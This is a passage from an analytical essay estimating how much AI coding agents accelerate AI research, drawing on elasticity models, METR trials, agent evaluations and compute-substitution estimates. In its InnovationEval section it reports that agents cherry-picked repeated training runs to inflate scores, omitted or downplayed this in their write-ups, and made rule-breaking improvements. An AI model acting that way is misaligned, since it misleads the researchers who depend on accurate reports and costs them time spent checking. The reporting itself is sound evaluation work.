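| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

The estimate now depends heavily on σ. Near σ = 1, a small change in σ changes the estimate by a percentage about forty times as large as when M was 8. If we know only that σ is between 0.5 and 1, the estimate could be anywhere from 3.7 to 6.7.

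Kwa's plausibility test also gives strange results. If coding is at most about 23 times faster, σ must be about 2, and researchers must be twelve times as productive and spend 96% of their hours coding. It is easier to believe that code output stopped being a good measure of useful work than that all of this happened by September. Coding agents did improve over the summer, so the true coding uplift may be above 23, but the bottom row requires much more than better agents.

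The quarterly growth is another reason for caution. By Kwa's account, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A rise to 45 in the third quarter would be more than a fivefold jump in three months, after a rise of about 40% in the previous three. As Montoro points out, the prospectus doesn't state how much of the code reaches users without human changes. It also doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, so the two figures may not count the same thing.

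The model also fits this period less well. It assumes that writing code takes researchers' time, so the amount of code shows how they value an hour of coding compared with an hour of other work. But an engineer who leaves twenty agents running overnight spends almost no time on the code they produce, so code output can rise enormously without anyone choosing to give up other work for it.

### Is the additional code worth as much?

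To get his estimate of 2.8, Kwa treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written before AI. He examines several reasons this could be wrong.

AI may use more lines to do the same job. The best direct evidence comes from METR's randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Among the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds, finished changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa uses a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, which lowers researcher uplift to roughly 2 even if all code is equally useful.

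Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the rise, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and he thinks later models were not much wordier than earlier ones. The rise from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline should therefore mostly reflect additional functions. This argument is reasonable, but Kwa acknowledges that if agents become so fast that nobody has time to read their code, that alone could make the code bloated.

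Additional functions can also be worth very little. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. Kwa accepts that his colleagues write plenty of such code, but replies that it must have some value if people use their time sensibly. Someone who spends an hour with an agent on a program that would have taken 25 hours by hand must think the program is worth at least an hour of other work. Each of those 25 hours is then worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour. The formula already partly accounts for the low value of extra code, because when σ is low, each additional piece adds much less than the last.

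Data on published software show that a large increase in code can come with only a small increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues found that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%, but that the gains shrank sharply between commits and finished software. For interactive coding agents, a blog review of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports 8.4 times as many lines of code, slightly more than Anthropic's multiple, but only 1.2 times as many releases. Using the growth in commits and releases in Amdahl's formula, the reviewer estimated that AI speeds up about 35% of the work, which limits the overall speedup to a factor of 1.53. The loss may be smaller in research, because a script that answers one question can be valuable even if it is never released.

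Kwa also considers whether researchers spend too much time on coding because it has become convenient or fun. This would challenge a central assumption of his method, which infers the value of code from people's decision to produce it. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and researchers should cut coding to 17% of their hours, but they enjoy working with agents and keep coding for half the day. An eightfold rise in code then gives an uplift of only 1.78, and a forty-five-fold rise gives 1.96. The extra code would be of ordinary quality, but the researchers would be doing too little of the other work that research needs.

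Kwa finds it plausible that people choose coding because they enjoy it, and he expects the resulting waste to grow as AI improves. But he thinks such habits have a secondary effect on code output. This is his judgement, as he has no data on how Anthropic's staff choose between tasks.

### Uneven speedups and the people in the average

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would do serious damage. To allow for this, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If each kind took half of the coding time before AI, the eightfold rise implies that people now write low-stakes code 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. The researcher uplift then falls to 2.49. Kwa considers a low-stakes share of 30% to 90% of coding time plausible, and the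 uplift is 2.66 at 30% and 2.33 at 90%.

In a more extreme version, AI speeds up work on a small amount of unimportant code more than twentyfold and doesn't speed up work on important code at all. Kwa rejects this because people now write very little code by hand, so they presumably gain something from AI on most of it. The argument isn't conclusive, since people may use agents to save effort and not only time. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger writing as TFD reanalysed a later METR trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. These differences are real but fairly small, although the trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

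The people included in Anthropic's average may also have changed. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. If sales staff began to write small programs with Claude, they would lower the average unless they wrote more than a typical engineer, so the true rise would be larger than eightfold. If people who rarely code had stopped contributing, the average would have risen without anyone becoming more productive, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely. The mix of jobs is a more serious problem. The average covers people who build products as well as people who do research, and Kwa accepts that if the gains went mainly to jobs outside research, research would have sped up less.

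Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the analysis, agreed that a researcher uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number, because "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise represents only about 2.5 times as much real code. That gives a researcher uplift of about 1.6 when σ is 1. He was also less willing to dismiss the question of which people the average covers.

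Kwa published the objection alongside his analysis and kept a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone. He argues that an uplift below 2 would need very large effects from wordiness, useless code or badly spent time. But the effects multiply, so several moderate ones are enough to bring the uplift below 2, as in Rush's calculation. A range of about 1.6 to 2.8 for the second quarter of 2026 covers both positions, and the evidence on published software makes the lower half hard to rule out. Both estimates leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

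### Speed and value

Measuring the gain directly would avoid these assumptions, but it has proved difficult. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Because the tools have improved so much since, the trial is now useful mainly as a warning that people can misjudge their own speed.

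METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

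Another method is to estimate how long today's work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had a language model make this estimate for seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, using records of their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the staff actually spent on tasks where they used the agent. Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced changes on 8% of their working days that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. This method counts the speedup as Gustafson did and, like his, tends to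 overstate its value.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI had tripled their speed, but the median multiplier for value was between 1.4 and 2 across three questions. Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. For two of the seven responses that claimed very large gains, METR could look at the public results of the work and was confident that the respondents had overstated the gains.

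The gap between speed and value is roughly what the elasticity model predicts. Suppose that half of a respondent's work was coding, that AI helped only with that half, and that a threefold speedup refers to the tasks they do now. Coding must then be five times faster if σ is 1, which raises value by a factor of 2.24, or nine times faster if σ is 0.5, which raises it by a factor of 2.25. Both gains are a little above the respondents' estimates.

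Anthropic's internal poll allows a similar calculation for people who develop AI. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 employees from its research teams estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one literal reading of the estimate, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours' work in every hour.

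The poll asked about the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. On a fixed set of tasks with a coding share of one half, faster coding alone could not produce more than a twofold gain. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys may instead have been thinking of the tasks they now do with AI. If so, and if all the help was with coding, a fourfold speedup corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.6, whether σ is 0.5 or 1. This figure is close to Kwa's central estimate, but it relies on the same model and on people's ability to judge their own speed.

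## Choosing what to study and judging the results

Even with instant coding, the hypothetical arithmetic project would take 50 hours, including 42 spent choosing the question, designing the experiment, analysing the results and deciding what to do next. The maximum speedup stays at 2x only if people keep doing this work at the same pace as before.

### What research judgement involves

Choosing a direction means picking one idea out of dozens before anyone knows which will work, and later deciding whether to continue or give up. In the arithmetic project, the researcher has to guess whether the order of the training examples matters more than their quality, and whether a gain in a small model is likely to carry over to a large one.

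To design the experiment, the researcher has to find a comparison that can answer the question. If the model that starts with easy examples also sees more examples in total, a higher score doesn't show that the order helped. After seeing the scores, the researcher has to work out whether a two-point gain comes from the new order, chance or a bug.

Coding is easier to hand over to an AI agent than choosing research questions, because tests can check much of the code. An agent can run the tests, read the error message and try again within minutes, without a person. Developers can also train models on such tasks by rewarding programs that pass. No such test exists for a research question, whose value becomes clear weeks or months later, if at all, and nobody finds out what the rejected questions would have led to. For some training methods, the only conclusive trial is a full-scale run that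 costs millions of dollars. Anyone who wants to check an agent's choice before the results are in has to think the question through, which takes about as long as making the choice themselves.

Working hours also understate how much these choices matter. Suppose coding is ten times faster, so the project takes 55 hours. If an agent then takes over the 10 hours of choosing the question and reading earlier studies, the project takes 45 hours, a further speedup of 1.22. But if the agent's questions lead to a useful result only half as often as the researcher's, the researcher gets 0.61 times as many useful results per hour as before.

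### Tasks that agents finish alone

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. Agents still needed a lot of steering, and someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

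OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rate of 46% in October for tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

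Doubling an agent's success rate can turn a slight slowdown into a speedup. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. With a success rate of p, the expected time in hours is 0.75 + 3(1 − p). At 23% this is 3.06 hours, slightly longer than doing the task by hand. At 46% it is 2.37 hours, a speedup of 1.27. In practice, researchers can often rescue part of a failed attempt, so they probably gain more, but the time spent checking limits the gain at any success rate.

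The rates also vary greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Inference code is a specialised field in which small inefficiencies are expensive, so the lower figure is too narrow a basis for the conclusion in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) that agents stumble on "core software engineering". The two figures show that agents find some coding harder than some of the work around it, so the coding share f is only a rough guide to what AI can take over.

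Success rates are weak evidence of how well agents set research direction, because a classifier needs an outcome to grade and researchers seldom delegate these decisions, as the tiny share of planning in agents' output showed. OpenAI's November interviews are more informative. The Rundown AI reports that researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas the study sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the coding agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

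Academic scientists also keep much of the judgement to themselves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when they were exploring a field, but when they were working on a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a correction, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

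### Whole research projects

An agent that can finish a delegated task may still be unable to run a project from idea to result. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to measure whether agents can do the latter, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its early results. Agents had to invent a method of post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Their method had to beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

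Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) and no internet access. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to have been copied from older techniques. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules.

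Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Because scores vary by chance, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Someone therefore had to check every result, which took up human time that the agents were supposed to save.

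Knowing the original method helped the agents less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments. Fable 5 could not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. But Fable 5.1's failure may have more to do with judgement than coding, because a researcher who trusted the idea would have checked the experiments for faults before abandoning it.

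InnovationEval's early results come from a single paper, so 15% is a poor estimate of what agents can do in general. The comparison is also unfair to the agents because SDPO is a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably don't produce one. It would be fairer to compare the agents with a group of human researchers given the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

A test at Princeton separated engineering from judgement more clearly. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent investigate them before the papers were public. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question. One task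 was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network.

The agent did all the engineering without human help. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, wrote a plausible review of earlier work, and caught some of its own fabrications. The authors nevertheless gave it 2 out of 6 for one project and 1 out of 6 for the other. It settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. Because it reviewed its own work too leniently, it kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing credit unused, so more of either would not have helped. Some researchers blame the software around the model and think tighter controls would fix part of the problem. Kapoor's team is still improving that software.

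*InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found similar weaknesses in models from 2025, including impatience, poor resource management and overreliance on standard templates. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested newer models on Epoch AI's own work, which includes planning research projects as well as graphic design. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%. This average covers several kinds of work, so their score for planning alone could be higher or lower.

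### Choosing between ideas

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgement on a task that involved no engineering. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

The best model's 60% is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Tossing a coin would match 46 on average, and 55 or more about 4% of the time. The best model was only slightly better than chance, and its score is more likely to be luck because it was picked out as the highest. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had improved greatly at coding and mathematics but had made no visible progress on this test.

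But the experts' labels are opinions, and the test does not measure which proposals would have worked. A model with unusual but sound preferences would get a low score. With so few pairs, a score a little below 50% could also be due to chance. The results are good evidence that current models don't choose as experts do, but weaker evidence that they choose badly.

A study at Anthropic in the same month had a very different result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents research ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

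These agents had a measure for each failure. An agent that can measure how often a model flatters people can try one remedy after another and check the score each time, without knowing in advance which will work, much as a coding agent does with failing tests. Each attempt also takes little compute when the models are small. People had already done a large part of the work that needs judgement by deciding that these failures mattered and finding ways to measure them.

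The agents in InnovationEval also had scores to improve, but a clear measure was not enough. Inventing a training method that beats a strong one is probably harder than reducing a well-understood failure in a small model, and each attempt takes far more computing. The agents also used their scores to make useless methods look good, so a measure can replace judgement only if someone makes sure that a higher score means real progress.

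### Can more attempts make up for weaker judgement?

Anthropic's result supports an argument that faster coding could reduce the need for good judgement, which would raise the limit on how much it can speed up research. If writing code takes almost no time, a researcher no longer has to pick the best idea beforehand, because an agent with mediocre judgement can try a hundred ideas and keep whatever works. This is one way code could replace other work and push the elasticity σ above zero.

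A simple model shows when the argument works. It assumes that the quality of ideas is normally distributed, measured in standard deviations above the average idea. Someone tests n randomly chosen ideas and keeps the one with the best result. If the tests are perfect, the expected quality of that idea is the expected maximum of n random draws from the distribution. If test results have a correlation of r with true quality, it is r times that.

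| Ideas tried | Quality of the chosen idea, perfect test | Same, test with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

A researcher could instead look at 20 ideas and try only the most promising. If the researcher's hunches have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the chosen idea has an expected quality of 0.93. Someone with no judgement but a perfect test can do slightly better by trying four ideas at random and keeping the best. If the test is only as reliable as the researcher's hunches, they have to try all 20 to match the researcher. Trying more ideas can therefore replace judgement where tests are reliable, as they seem to have been in Anthropic's study. It helps far less when small experiments are a poor guide to what works in a large model.

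The table also shows diminishing returns, since going from 10 attempts to 100 improves the best idea by only 63%. Returns would shrink more slowly if a few ideas were far better than the rest. For example, the value of the best idea might grow with the square root of the number of attempts, so that ten times as many attempts would make it about 3.2 times as good. Nobody knows which pattern fits AI research, but breakthroughs such as the transformer suggest that some ideas are exceptionally good.

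The model makes the doubtful assumption that an agent can draw on the whole range of ideas. METR tested this assumption in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in April 2026. METR calculated that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1% of improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based the hours on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record.

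METR then let six AI models try to improve the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. It summarised the results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. If A(x) is the percentage gain an agent achieves with x dollars, the horizon is the value of x at which A(x) = x/2,500. Agents give better value than people only on budgets below the horizon.

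Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found only random variation. Over its whole run, Opus 4.8 found a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while $10,000 of human work would have produced roughly 4%. The horizons depend heavily on METR's estimate of human costs, which is very uncertain. If each 1% improvement cost only $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

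GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of its solution, most of them small adjustments to a handful of settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two leading models' ideas good enough to adopt but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The exceptions included the maintainer's favourite, GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data. METR argues that an agent limited to easy ideas soon exhausts them, leaving little for a second agent of the same kind to find. On this view, the 650 variants came from a small part of the range of possible ideas, so they were worth much less than 650 independent attempts.

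The comparison was unfair to the agents in one respect, because their budget included computing, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the human figure covered only labour. METR thinks a more economical set-up would make the agents cheaper but hardly raise the best improvement they found. By March 2026, contributors, most of them human, had already improved the program dozens of times, so few easy gains were left. Agents may do much better on problems that few people have worked on. Newer models may do better too, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

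The human contributors' experience also suggests that judgement remains scarce. Both said that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and that once an idea worked, carrying it out was usually quick. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects this bottleneck to become common across the field. He thinks models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, and that good ideas could then become much more valuable than good execution.

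Each attempt also takes a person's attention. Suppose that testing an idea takes 12 hours of coding and 3 hours of planning and reading results. In 60 hours, a researcher can test four ideas. With instant coding, they can test 20, and if testing perfectly identifies the best idea, its quality rises from 1.03 to 1.87. Five times as many experiments make the best idea only 1.8 times as good, before counting the cost of running them. Agents could also read the results, but InnovationEval showed why someone would still have to check their conclusions.

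Scientists' backlogs of untested ideas already seem to be growing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which in a 40-hour week would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

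The study's explanation is that later stages, such as testing and checking, become the bottleneck as earlier ones get easier. A backlog can also grow because AI suggests many hypotheses that aren't worth testing, in which case the bottleneck is judging which ones are. Many of these scientists work in fields where experiments need a laboratory, so the figures may not carry over to AI research, where an agent can run experiments itself if it has the chips.

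## Experiment compute as a second input

Researchers who code faster still have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Suppose a cluster has room for twenty trial runs of the arithmetic experiment each week, and coding agents let the researcher prepare forty. The researcher gains something by picking the most promising twenty, or by shrinking some runs so that more fit, but progress doesn't double. A researcher uplift of 2 therefore speeds up software progress by less than a factor of 2, and how much less depends on how well extra work can make up for missing chips.

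### Greenblatt's formula

The exponents in Tadepalli's model also appear in an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Let L be researcher uplift and E be experiment compute, each as a multiple of what the company would have had without AI. Then:

software progress = L^0.55 × E^0.45

With compute fixed, E is 1. A researcher uplift of 2 then makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, and Kwa's 2.83 makes it 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of software progress takes an uplift of about 3.5. In practice, research compute is growing at Anthropic and elsewhere, but that growth would speed up research even if nobody coded any faster.

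The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose staff worked X times faster, with X times as much experiment compute, would do the same research in 1/X of the time. This reasoning doesn't determine the split between labour and compute. Greenblatt chose 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute by judgement, and finds any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and he doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

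| Labour exponent | L = 2 | L = 2.83 | L = 4 | L needed to double software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.07 | 2.64 | 2.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 2.14 | 3.5 |
| 0.33 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 10 |

Company budgets offer a less subjective way to choose the exponents. A sensible company shifts money between chips and salaries until an extra dollar spent on either would speed up research equally. At that point, each input's exponent equals its share of spending, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a labour exponent of about 0.33. That cost includes final training runs, which aren't experiments, so salaries' share of research spending alone would be somewhat higher.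 Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also put the compute exponent at about two-thirds.

By this standard, 0.55 looks high for labour. But a budget reflects only what a company believes chips and staff are worth, and that belief could be wrong. Companies now also buy a third input, the compute that runs their agents, and its share of spending is not public.

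Anthropic may have had an even lower exponent in mind. Its staff poll put the productivity gain at about 4x, and it estimated that doubling overall AI progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40x. Greenblatt thinks about 5.3x would be enough. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to bigger training runs, so doubling overall progress would require software progress to go 2.5 times as fast. If that took a productivity gain of 40x, the labour exponent would be only 0.25. Greenblatt suspects that the poll captured general impressions more than researchers' true productivity gain, in which case the two estimates may not conflict.

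### How a ceiling appears

Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling. Researchers working a million times faster on today's chips would make software progress 2,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe if their ideas still need testing. The formula is the special case in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute is 1. The general version, with a as the weight on labour, is:

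software progress = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ measures how well labour replaces chips, whereas in Kwa's model it measured how well code replaces other work. When σ is below 1 and E stays at 1, software progress cannot exceed:

(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This ceiling is stricter than the one on researcher uplift because researchers can use time saved on coding for analysis, but can't turn it into chips. If σ is 0, faster researchers add nothing. The table uses a labour weight of 0.55.

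| σ | L = 2 | L = 2.83 | L = 10 | L without bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.68 | 6.4 |
| 0.83 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 3.1 | about 50 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 3.5 | no limit |

Most of the literature on σ concerns AI that automates research completely, where the right-hand columns apply and the speedup could be 2 or 50 depending on σ. Faster coding alone probably produces an uplift of 2 or 3. In that range, the speedup is about the same whether σ is 0.7 or 1, and only a value well below 0.5 would remove most of the gain. The uplift needed to double software progress depends more heavily on σ. It is 3.5 when σ is 1, 4.3 when σ is 0.7 and 11 when σ is 0.5, and below about 0.46 no uplift is enough.

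### Two estimates in opposite directions

Economists have estimated σ for labour and capital in other industries. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a range equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87. A "software intelligence explosion" would be a runaway acceleration in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. The estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap software progress at about 6 times its present speed if labour and compute had equal weights. Davidson doubts that this estimate applies to AI research, because most such estimates come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them faster or cleverer.

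Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI companies. Their method relies on chips having become much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily a company can replace researchers' work with computing, the more it will respond by increasing compute per researcher. σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

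Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58 when they used raw compute as the input, so compute and labour replace each other easily and there is no ceiling on the speedup. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as a company's research compute divided by the compute it used to train its models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

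A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support both answers. Over several years, its wages double, the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth, and its research compute per researcher grows from 1 unit to 100. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold while researchers have become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, so σ is about 1.5. But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown a hundredfold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size now takes 100 times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much, or five times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as it used to, despite their higher relative price, so σ is 0.

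Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version uses better data. But if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to below zero. Alternative samples and methods gave estimates of 0.89 to 2.77 for raw compute and −0.77 to 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. The 0.89 estimate, which came from a different way of calculating compute prices, is just low enough to imply a ceiling on the speedup, though one in the hundreds.

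The larger problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they spent on research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. An error in that fraction would not matter if the true fraction never changed. But holding it constant also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at each company, so the estimate of zero partly follows from the assumption. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which is a very different division even allowing for different definitions.

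Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Few people could answer precisely enough from experience to distinguish a σ of 1 from a σ of 0.5. If σ is 1, doubling the researchers gives 1.46 times the progress and doubling the compute gives 1.37 times. If σ is 0.5, the figures are 1.38 and 1.29.

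In a comment on Davidson's post, Greenblatt argued from history that σ can't be very low. The compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in thirteen years, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If people and chips were poor substitutes, a shortage of people should have made additional chips nearly useless, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. That share has not shrunk. Davidson found this convincing against a low σ for raw compute. The argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because training runs grew along with the supply of chips.

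Greenblatt also asked what would happen if a company's staff thought ten times more slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise expect that this would slow AI progress dramatically. If σ is 0.5, the company would progress at 17% of the normal speed, yet researchers ten times faster than today's would only double the normal speed. Greenblatt thinks it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping just above the present level. But a company that can buy both staff and chips will stop buying either once it no longer helps, so the company would tend to end up near that point whatever σ is. Davidson points out that AI companies pay heavily for top researchers, and that the researchers ask for more compute.

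### Ideas that show their worth only at scale

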